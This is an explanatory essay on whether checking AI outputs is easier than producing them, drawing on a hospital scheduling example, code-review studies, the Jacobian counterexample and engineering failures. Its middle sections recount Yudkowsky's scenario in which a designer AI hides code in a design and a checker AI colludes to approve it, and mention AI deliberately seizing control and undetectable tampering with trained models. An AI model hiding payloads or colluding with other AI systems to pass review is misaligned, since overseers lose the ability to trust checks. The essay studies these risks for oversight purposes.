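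*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI systems before they have to compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams are more efficient, they may win even when their work reflects human values less well.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička objects that accounts like the one by Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss of influence worse, but none that slows the losses down. He expects the path to branch, reverse or change suddenly, because people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology.

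He is probably right that a slide without any serious opposition is unlikely, but that doesn't show the opposition will be strong enough. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing that kind of leverage. Jedlička also includes lock-in among the social processes he thinks they neglect, and lock-in would make a late reversal harder. So the disagreement is largely about whether people will react while they can still change course.

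### Repair, shared tests and new rules

Many contributions remove problems, unlike the thousand considered so far. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 reports of security vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

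Of the 45 reports, 41 described something worth fixing, and one could have done harm. That is a good ratio, provided somebody checks the reports before acting on them. About two weeks after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still waiting for a fix. Stenberg wrote on one of his slides, "These bugs already existed", so there are so many reports partly because flaws had gone unnoticed for years.

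Shared tests also cover interactions in fewer runs than the number of pairs suggests. Imagine a program with 1,000 on/off options. Each pair of options has four combinations of settings, which makes almost two million combinations in all. A single test sets all 1,000 options, so it tries one combination for every pair. After 100 tests with random settings, the chance that even one of the two million combinations remains untried is less than one in a million.

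This works only if the test can detect a bad result. The hospital could run the whole program through thirty simulated nights and still miss the lost postponement counts, unless it checked whether any patient was passed over more than three times. Random settings also rarely trigger faults that need many conditions at once. A fault that requires ten particular settings would appear in only about one test in a thousand.

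Institutions also adapt, sometimes clumsily. In early 2026 curl moved its security reports to a different website, then called the move a mistake and went back within about a month, as *curl security moves again* (2026) explains. In October it began handling less serious reports in public so that more people could help. It also cut to two the number of proposed code changes each contributor may have open at once, which Stenberg announced in his weekly email of October 24. STOC describes its rules as experiments. These changes came within months, but Stenberg wrote in October that all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded, so it is too early to say that institutions have caught up.

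### Telling accumulation from repair

A count of reported flaws can't show which view is right, because it rises both when contributors add more flaws and when people search harder. Knowing how old the flaws are would help. If most newly found flaws are ten years old, people are working through a backlog. If more and more of them date from the last few months, new contributions are probably making the program worse, though some of the rise could come from tools that catch new flaws sooner.

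A better test would be to save a copy of the program every year and run today's scanner on all the copies, so that improvements in the scanner don't distort the comparison. As contributions increase, the number of serious flaws should rise if flaws are accumulating, and stay level or fall if repairs are at least keeping up. The scanner would still miss faults like the shortest-first rule, so the hospital should also run each copy on the same difficult waiting list and compare the longest waits.

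Nobody has such a simple measure for society as a whole. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, to look for tipping points, and to measure which remedies work. The hospital could start small by recording how often a patient's complaint changes the schedule and turning the program off for a day each year to see whether the staff can still manage without it.

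## Whether checking an output is easier than producing it

The hospital's testers approved the shortest-first rule, and its reviewers later approved a thousand changes one at a time. The hospital depends heavily on these checks because limits on the service don't determine what its output will do years later. That would be fine if checking a program were much easier than writing one. Some researchers think it nearly always is, while others think checking is no easier for the outputs that matter most.

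### What a reviewer has to catch

The answer depends partly on what the reviewer is looking for.

| Fault | Example at the hospital | What a reviewer needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | The program books two patients into one room at the same time | The program and a statement of what it should do |
| Function nobody asked for | The program sends the waiting list to an outside address | The program and the original request |
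| Behaviour under rare conditions | Operation numbers run out after the 100,000th operation | The program to find the limit, and the hospital's figures to know when it will matter |
| Harmful interaction with the place of use | A nightly copy from the central database wipes out the count of postponements | Knowledge of the hospital's other systems |
| Correct work toward a badly chosen goal | The hospital asked for as many operations per day as possible, and got them | Knowledge of what patients need and what might change |

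A reviewer who had only the program and the request could find ordinary errors and unrequested functions, but could study the program for a year without learning about the nightly copy.

Code that runs only under a rare condition is hard to trigger with tests, but the condition may be easy to spot by reading the code. The University of Waterloo's *W13 Review*, a set of lecture slides on software testing, gives the example of code that runs only if `hash(x) == 10`. A hash function scrambles its input into a number that looks random. If there are about 4.3 billion possible numbers, a million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of running that code. Someone reading the program would notice the condition immediately and could ask why a scheduler needs it.

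Reading wouldn't have helped as much with the shortest-first rule, which looked sensible to anyone who wasn't thinking about a longer waiting list. A simulation can show within minutes how the rule handles a longer list, but somebody has to think of testing one. The Waterloo slides include the warning "You can only verify what you have specified," and much of the work of checking is therefore thinking of what to test.

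### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that people can't check the outputs they would most need from a very powerful AI. The argument is part of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster, which MIRI hosts on its website. It goes roughly like this:

1. An output has its effects through the real world, which people only partly understand.
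2. A system that is more capable than people in some field searches options that they don't, so they can't go through all the possibilities themselves.
3. An output that achieves something people can't already do must rely on facts about the world that they don't know.
4. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the output will do.

Yudkowsky focuses mainly on what he calls pivotal acts, which are powerful enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He concludes that no output is both powerful enough for this and checkable by people before they use it.

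The first premise is true even without AI. Around 1930, engineers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because they were neither flammable nor very poisonous, and chemists could confirm both. Chemists did not realise until 1974 that these gases would damage the ozone layer, so nobody had tested for that.

Yudkowsky's own example is an air conditioner. Someone from the thirteenth century who saw the design wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know. They could still build it and feel the cold air. So people can sometimes confirm that a design does its job without understanding it. Understanding matters more for effects they aren't looking for, such as damage to the ozone layer.

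The third premise is weaker than it looks, because people can often follow a solution they couldn't have found. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger when it concerns *all* the effects of an output, or an author who wants to deceive the reviewer. He points out that you couldn't guarantee the safety of a hostile person's plan even if that person were only as clever as you.

Giving the check to a second AI may not help. Yudkowsky imagines one AI that designs molecular machinery and another that checks the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer hides code in its design that would create a new superintelligence, which would divide the universe between the two AIs. The checker is capable enough to find the code and see what it would do, so it approves the design, and the people in charge see only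 the approval.

This story requires two AIs that would both sacrifice people for their own goals, and a design with enough room for the code. A strict limit on output size would leave no room for the code, but a design detailed enough to build from might have plenty.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that in practical research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He called Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

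In the same essay, Christiano writes that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity. But he rejects the idea that people need one decisive act from an AI. Systems could reduce the danger through many small contributions, by advancing safety research or demonstrating the risk convincingly. If he is right, people could use only outputs they can check, although these contributions bring the cumulative problems that the hospital had.

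He also doubts that advanced AI will necessarily know things in a way that people can't follow. He thinks it quite possible that most of its scientific knowledge will come from explicit reasoning and experiments, much as in human science. An AI could then show its working, and people could check the steps as well as the result.

Christiano notes that he states most of his disagreements without argument, and he bases his case that checking is easier than producing on experience. A lot of ordinary experience supports it. A scientist can review in a day a paper that took a year to write, and people can tell whether an app is useful to them without knowing how to program.

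### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment, replied that checking isn't easier in general. People often support the general claim with examples such as equations, which can be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Examples from NP therefore can't show that checking is easy elsewhere.

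His counterexample is the halting problem. Almost anyone can write a program that halts, but checking whether an arbitrary program halts may be impossible.

Critics answered that a client doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If the hospital can't tell whether a program will halt, it can send the program back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. Similarly, someone who orders a pile of sand at least six inches high and can't tell whether it's high enough can ask for a taller one. This is a good reply, and restricted programming languages work on the same principle.

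The reply is less convincing when the author is hostile. Such an author looks for a program that seems obviously safe but isn't, so the client would have no reason to send it back. Wentworth also stresses that reviewers often need to know something about every possible input. Suppose the scheduler's behaviour depends on 40 yes-or-no facts about the hospital. Trying all of the roughly one trillion combinations at one per second would take about 35,000 years, while checking a claim that one particular combination breaks the program would take a second.

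This difference suggests dividing the work so that AI systems search for flaws and people confirm the ones the systems report. Curl's maintainers already work this way when they sort through AI-written vulnerability reports. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, adds theoretical support by giving a precise sense in which finding true statements about a program is harder than checking supplied ones. A client would therefore benefit from asking for specific claims along with the program, such as "no patient record is ever deleted", and the reasons they are true.

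When people stop finding flaws, they still don't know whether any remain. In 2022 Wentworth illustrated this with a thought experiment. If missing one error in a paper meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel qualified to review papers. His critics replied that nobody would dare to write papers under that rule either, and that a decent chance of catching each problem is enough to make delegation worthwhile.

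Both points seem right, and which one matters more depends on the output. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten faults in the hospital's scheduler saves the hospital a lot of trouble, and someone can fix the tenth later. But relying on that reviewer as the only safeguard on a microbe would be dangerous, because the microbe can't be recalled.

The two sides also disagree about how much to infer from experience with hidden flaws. In contests where programmers write malicious code that looks innocent, the trick is usually easy to recognise once someone explains it. Wentworth objects that people wouldn't notice tricks too subtle to recognise, so the lack of known examples proves little. That is true of flaws nobody could ever confirm, but if those were common, we would also expect to find many flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and researchers can look for these.

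### A counterexample anyone can check

In July 2026 an AI system produced a clear example of an output that is hard to find but easy to check. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that he had used the company's model Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous old problem in algebra.

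The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another with polynomials, formulas that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volumes near a point. If the determinant isn't zero, the map can be undone near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone as a whole, so two different points never end up in the same place.

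With u = 1 + xy, the new map sends the point (x, y, z) to three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which a computer algebra program can confirm almost instantly. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place. For the second of these points, u is −1/2, and the three numbers are

(−13/16 + 9/16, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8, 2 + 9/2 − 13/2) = (−1/4, 0, 0).

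Anyone who can multiply fractions can do the same for the other two points, and the conjecture is then false in three dimensions. (It is still open in two.)

Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map has degree seven, so each of its three polynomials can have up to 120 coefficients. For the determinant to be constant, these coefficients have to satisfy about 1,300 equations. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

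The check doesn't depend on who wrote the map or on understanding why it works. The three points would still end up in the same place even if Fable had been careless or hostile. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with proof-checking software on the day of the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation afterwards, but Tao writes that he still has no completely satisfactory explanation for a key step.

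This is a clear case against the third premise of Yudkowsky's argument, since the map relies on a mathematical fact that nobody knew. It is less relevant to his first premise, because a counterexample in algebra doesn't have to work through the real world.

### Research proposals that experts judge differently

A research proposal is much easier to produce than a counterexample to a famous conjecture, and much harder to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model, again Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. By the paper's estimate, another researcher would have agreed on 77%.

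Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read and scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after discussion, and to an estimated 77% when that researcher had also scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other.

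The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear cases. It also measures agreement, not correctness, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. The models' scores are also uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

A commenter under the LessWrong post on *TASTE* argued that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to give a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read fifteen proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. More time would probably help, since one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements.

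But more careful reading can't settle every disagreement, because some depend on questions the proposal doesn't answer. In 23% of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently.

The probability a model gave that one proposal was better than another could change by up to 25 percentage points when their order was swapped. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. These faults may be easier to fix than the researchers' disagreements about the future.

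### What separates the two cases

The same model helped to disprove a famous conjecture but did only slightly better than chance at judging research proposals. The conjecture defines exactly what counts as a counterexample, and its formula contains everything needed to check one. The value of a research proposal has no such definition, because it depends on experiments nobody has run and on what people care about.

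AI does much better at research when its results can be measured. In Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), the best model worked on eight AI research problems by choosing experiments, seeing the results and choosing again. It matched the score of the best human expert on each problem with less than half the computing power. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents found better ways to reduce faults such as deception than 28 experienced researchers did. The agents and the researchers both worked on faults that public tests can measure. The paper recommends such problems partly because fixes can be judged by an objective test instead of a fallible person.

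A test like this only makes it easy to check what it measures, so Chen and colleagues also tried the best methods on longer conversations and on a test the agents hadn't optimised for. The improvements held up on both. Relying on one measure can mislead, as with the chatbots that advised shoppers, whose ratings rose while their customers did worse.

Asking whether the hospital's program ever books two patients into one room is like the question about the three points, while asking whether it will serve the region well for ten years is more like choosing a research proposal. The hospital can turn part of the second question into an easier one by requiring that nobody waits more than eighteen weeks in a simulation with twice as many patients. Somebody still has to choose that requirement, and the simulation has to be realistic.

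### Clean source code and a tampered compiler

A reviewer can also check the wrong thing. People write programs as source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions that the machine runs. Reviewers usually read the source code rather than those instructions.

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed why this matters in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker could tamper with a compiler in four steps:

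1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Change the source code again so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both of these changes.
3. Compile this source code once and install the result.
4. Remove both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the compiler's source code now will find nothing wrong with it. But the installed compiler will put both changes back when it compiles that code, so the tampering can survive every new version without appearing in any source code.

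David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) describes a way to detect this with a second, independent compiler. Suppose the hospital suspects compiler A and has compiler B. It uses B to compile A's source code, producing a new compiler, C. If A is clean, C should behave exactly as A does, although its instructions differ because B translates code differently. The hospital then compiles A's source code twice more, once with A and once with C.

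If A is clean, the two results should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way produce the same output from the same source code. If A adds something secret, only its result will contain the addition. The comparison requires a compiler to translate the same source code the same way every time, which developers can usually arrange.

Compiler B only has to compile A's source code correctly, without adding the same secret changes, so it doesn't have to be trustworthy in general. An attacker would have to tamper with both compilers, which is much harder if they come from unrelated developers. Yudkowsky's two AIs show how this independence could fail if the checker can gain by cooperating with the designer.

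A successful comparison shows only that the compiler matches its source code. The hospital would still have to read the scheduler's source code, because even a clean compiler would faithfully translate the shortest-first rule.

If the service delivers a trained model instead of a program, the hospital has no readable source code to compare it with. Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, some kinds of tampering with trained models can't be detected efficiently. The closest equivalent of Wheeler's method would be to repeat the training independently from known data and compare the results. That could take as much computation as the original training, and two runs may produce different models even if nobody has tampered with either.

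## How well people check software and engineering designs

Reviewers can miss a fault even when it is in plain view. The hospital's reviewers could read every line of the scheduling program, including the one that put the shortest operations first. To measure how often people miss faults, researchers have planted some in code and counted how many people find them. Similar experiments with building and aircraft designs are rarer, but investigators have worked out in detail how some dangerous designs passed review.

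### What a code review consists of

Programmers usually review each other's work one change at a time. The author submits a change with a short explanation, and a review tool shows colleagues the old and new lines side by side. They attach questions and suggestions to particular lines, the author answers or revises the code, and someone approves the change.

This is a lighter version of a method from the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described how teams at IBM inspected code. Four people, usually a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester, first studied the code alone. They then met for up to two hours while one of them explained it piece by piece and the others looked for errors. Afterwards the programmer fixed the errors, and the moderator made sure they were fixed. In one project, inspectors found 82% of all the errors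 discovered by the end of six months' use, and testers found the rest. That count excludes errors that only surfaced later, even years later.

Few teams now spend so much time on a review. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) examines reviews at Microsoft, where 44% of the programmers surveyed said their main reason for reviewing was to find defects. But only 78 of 570 review comments (14%) concerned defects. Of those, 65 were about small logic errors and five were about security. Another 29% of the comments suggested improvements such as clearer code.

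Programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of a review was understanding the change. Nearly all of them took longer to review files they didn't know, and most said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, often deeper and more detailed. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code. Still, a count of comments can't show how many defects the reviewers missed, because the code may have had few.

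### Experiments with known flaws

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, avoided this problem by planting the flaws themselves. They asked 146 people, most of them professional programmers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. In one version, the program inserted users' input directly into a database command, so users could add commands of their own. Nearly all security textbooks cover this flaw, called SQL injection. In the other, it accepted a quantity without checking it, so a user could gain by entering a negative number.

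After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code had a security flaw, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Both flaws have the same cause and a similar remedy, and everything needed to spot them was on the screen. The main difference is that SQL injection looks like a well-known mistake. Several people who found a flaw only on the second look said they hadn't been thinking about security the first time. Others had mistaken an ordinary bug, also planted by the researchers, for the security flaw.

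The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, so reviewers at work may do better. The Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection* describes an experiment in which paid reviewers also missed a lot. Thirty people searched a small web application with seven known security flaws, and nobody found all seven. Some did much better than others, but neither experience nor education predicted who would. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

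Reviewers with similar training look for similar things, so adding reviewers probably helps less than it would if their misses were independent. If they were independent, five reviewers who each had a 21% chance of noticing the unchecked quantity would have about a 70% chance of catching it between them. The shortest-first rule is more like the unchecked quantity than like SQL injection, because the line doesn't resemble a familiar mistake.

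### Reading speed and the size of a change

Fagan planned for a team to inspect about 150 lines of operating-system code an hour, after each member had prepared at about 125 lines an hour. He expected work on ordinary applications to go faster.

Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk tested a similar reading speed in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009). They used records from a training course in which programmers timed the reviews of their own programs. Later testing exposed defects that the reviews had missed, so Kemerer and Paulk could estimate what share each review had caught. Programmers who read no more than 200 lines an hour found over half the defects in their code.

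Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), a book from a company that sells review software, reports on about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. They also found fewer per line in changes longer than a few hundred lines. Clean code is quicker to read and long changes often contain routine material, which may explain some of these differences without any lapse in attention.

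One person reading 200 lines an hour would need 50 hours to read the hospital's ten thousand lines of code, which the coding service wrote in four hours.

### When programmers produce twice as much

In June 2025 a software company told its developers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by the number of changes each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The company also had more people writing code, so the total number of changes more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

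| Share of changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. It seems likely that reviewers were reading less closely, although a reviewer may also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding no problems.

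Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be writing fewer comments per line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Comments on the other changes could have fallen because busy reviewers have less time for everyone's work, or because many of those changes also involved AI but showed no signs of it.

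Other evidence conflicts, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes that people made with AI had no explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that projects accepted more than half of the changes written by AI agents without human review in mid-2025, but only about 14% by early 2026, the same share as for human work. However, for 40% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on whether that developer counts as independent.

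When reviewers do comment on AI-written code, the discussion tends to be longer. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared conversations about particular pieces of code in 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. Similarly, a study by He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The longer discussions are compatible with the rise in silent approvals because Zhong and colleagues counted only code that somebody had commented on.

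Developers have started to use AI to keep up with code review. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used it to understand a change or guide their review, and a quarter used it to decide which parts of their reviews deserved the most attention.

More code also hasn't led to a matching increase in finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Some of the extra work may be held up in review, though these figures can't show that.

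### What a stable revert rate can show

If reviewers at the company were reading less closely, more bad changes would probably get through. Programmers often revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble, but the share of changes that were reverts fell slightly while output doubled. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the programmer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

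This is good evidence against a surge of errors that show up within days. We would also expect this result if many of the comments reviewers stopped writing had been about style. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and they don't rule out a loss of quality that takes longer to appear.

A revert rate is a poor measure of slow faults. Suppose these faults surface as slowly as the security vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied, which lasted 1,501 days on average. If a company accepts changes at a steady rate for ten months, only about 9% of the slow faults in them will have surfaced by the end. If AI doubled the number of such faults from 10 to 20 per thousand changes, the company would see only about one more fault per thousand changes in that time. Programmers might not revert the change responsible, because after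 several months other code depends on it and a new fix is safer. The revert rate would also have shown no problem with the shortest-first rule for more than five years.

### A million lines in eleven days

The rewriting of Bun in May 2026 is an extreme case of AI writing code faster than people can read it. Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs, and it is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes the project. Bun had suffered from memory errors for years, and the programming language Rust catches many such errors before a program can run. Sumner, whose company Anthropic had bought, therefore had Claude translate Bun from the language Zig into Rust. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and the translation took eleven days.

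The final change added 1,009,272 lines, and by July the Rust code came to about 780,000. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need

780,000 / 200 = 3,900 hours

to read it. Eleven days have only 264 hours, so somebody who read day and night would have got through about 7% of the code. A team working eight-hour days would have needed 45 people to finish on time. At its fastest, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, enough to keep 390 careful readers busy.

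A translation may be quicker to review than new code, because a reader can compare the two versions. But the reader would then also have to read the Zig version, which was another 535,000 lines, not counting comments.

Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun's tests are written in a third language, so the same ones could run on both versions. On Linux there were about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner accepted the new version only after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and made sure that none had been skipped or deleted. As the code was written, two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece for reasons it might fail. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real differences, and read a lot of the code next to the original.

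By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. In one, a temporary number that Claude had left in the code lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects were big enough to exceed the lower limit. (The hospital's five-digit operation numbers would have failed for the same reason.) Another fault came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Rust, the version for programmers ran the whole line, but the version for users skipped a step, so the fault appeared only in the users' version.

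Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, and the Rust version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig release. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined an installed copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it contained the Rust version. But Sumner was writing less than two months after accepting the port, so the 19 faults include only those that surfaced quickly.

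Bun was also an unusually good candidate because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and its developers had spent years writing tests for it. Few projects have tests that thorough. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed ordinary tests. The hospital had no earlier program to compare with.

### Checking a structure

A structural engineer estimates the loads on a building, works out the force on each part, and chooses the size of each part and how to connect them. A second engineer may go through these calculations line by line, repeat the important ones independently, or just look over the drawings for anything that seems too small. The company that makes the steelwork then draws each piece in detail and sends these shop drawings to the engineer for approval.

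Mark Stewart and Robert Melchers compared several kinds of checking in *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989). They concluded that engineers who check their own work mostly catch small slips, such as arithmetic mistakes, and seldom catch a misunderstanding. An engineer who misunderstands how a load travels through a building will usually still misunderstand it when rereading the design. An independent checker is more likely to catch the error, especially with enough time.

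At ETH Zurich in the 1970s, Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider examined about 800 cases of damage to structures. They judged that the next person to handle the documents could have caught about a third of the errors in time just by reading carefully, and that additional checks could have caught more than half. They made these judgments after the damage, when the errors were much easier to see. Even so, it seems people could have found most of them.

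### The Hyatt Regency walkways

In July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell during a dance, killing 114 people. One had hung directly above the other. In the original design, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, and each walkway rested on its own set of nuts on the rods.

The steel company found this awkward to build and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one to hang the upper walkway from the ceiling and the other to hang the lower walkway from the upper one. In the original design, a nut under the upper walkway carried the weight that one walkway puts on each of its supports. After the change it carried twice that, because the lower walkway now hung from the same beam.

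The engineers approved the shop drawings with this change. Nobody calculated the load on the connection between the rod and the upper beam. The engineers thought the steel company would design that connection, and the steel company thought the engineers' drawing was the finished design. Federal investigators later found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the building code required. The change cut this to about 30%.

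A reviewer who compared the two drawings could have found the doubled load with a one-line sum. The reviewers also had a warning when part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction in 1979. The engineers investigated that collapse and assured the architect that the whole lobby was safe.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle of the aircraft to the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

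Boeing's engineers used a simulator to test what would happen if MCAS moved the plane's nose when it shouldn't. They assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it within seconds. But according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, they simulated only the movement, and not the sensor failure that might cause it. In a real failure, the pilots' controls also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts appeared about airspeed and altitude. The engineers hadn't tested whether pilots could correct the movement while dealing with these warnings.

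Boeing also changed the design during the review. It at first let MCAS move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some of the officials approving the aircraft were still using the earlier figure.

In both cases the reviewers were qualified and had access to the design, and neither fault took new science to understand. In Kansas City they treated a change as a manufacturing detail, and at Boeing they tested one effect of a failure without the others. More reading time might not have helped, because a reviewer can read every line of a drawing or safety analysis without doing a calculation that the document omits.

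### Why most products are safe anyway

Most buildings stay standing, and flying is extremely safe. In 2017, nobody worldwide died in a commercial passenger jet crash. Individual reviewers are too unreliable to explain this safety record on their own.

Engineers combine different kinds of checks. Suppose a design review catches 60% of serious faults, tests catch 70% of those that remain, and a trial with a few users catches 80% of the rest. Then only

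0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.4%

of the faults reach everyone. This calculation assumes that a fault that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. That is more plausible for a review followed by a physical test than for two reviews by similar people.

Engineers also build in a margin for errors that nobody finds. An aircraft's wings must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. At the Hyatt Regency, the error used up more than the whole margin, but the walkways still stood for a year because they usually carried far less than the load the code required them to bear.

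Introducing a new system in stages limits how many people a fault can affect. Bun's developers offered the Rust version as a preview before making it the standard release, so people who wanted a stable version could wait. The hospital could try its program in one department for a month. The trial would expose a double booking within days, but it wouldn't expose the shortest-first rule unless the staff filled the waiting list with invented patients.

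People also have to act on what they learn from early use. After the first 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of the procedure for stopping the nose-down movement and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

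## Checking by AI reviewers and by formal proof

At the company that told its developers to double their output, AI systems took on much of the reviewing and people did less. An AI reviewer could read the hospital's ten thousand lines in minutes, and ten could read them at the same time. Whether this makes up for the drop in human review depends on what AI reviewers notice, and on whether ten notice much more than one.

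### Drexler's competing critics

Drexler expected people to check very capable AI systems with the help of other, equally capable systems. Some would propose answers, others would criticise them, and others would monitor the results in use and warn people or step in. The obvious objection comes from Yudkowsky's story about staples and paperclips, in which the checker approves a harmful design because the checker benefits from it.

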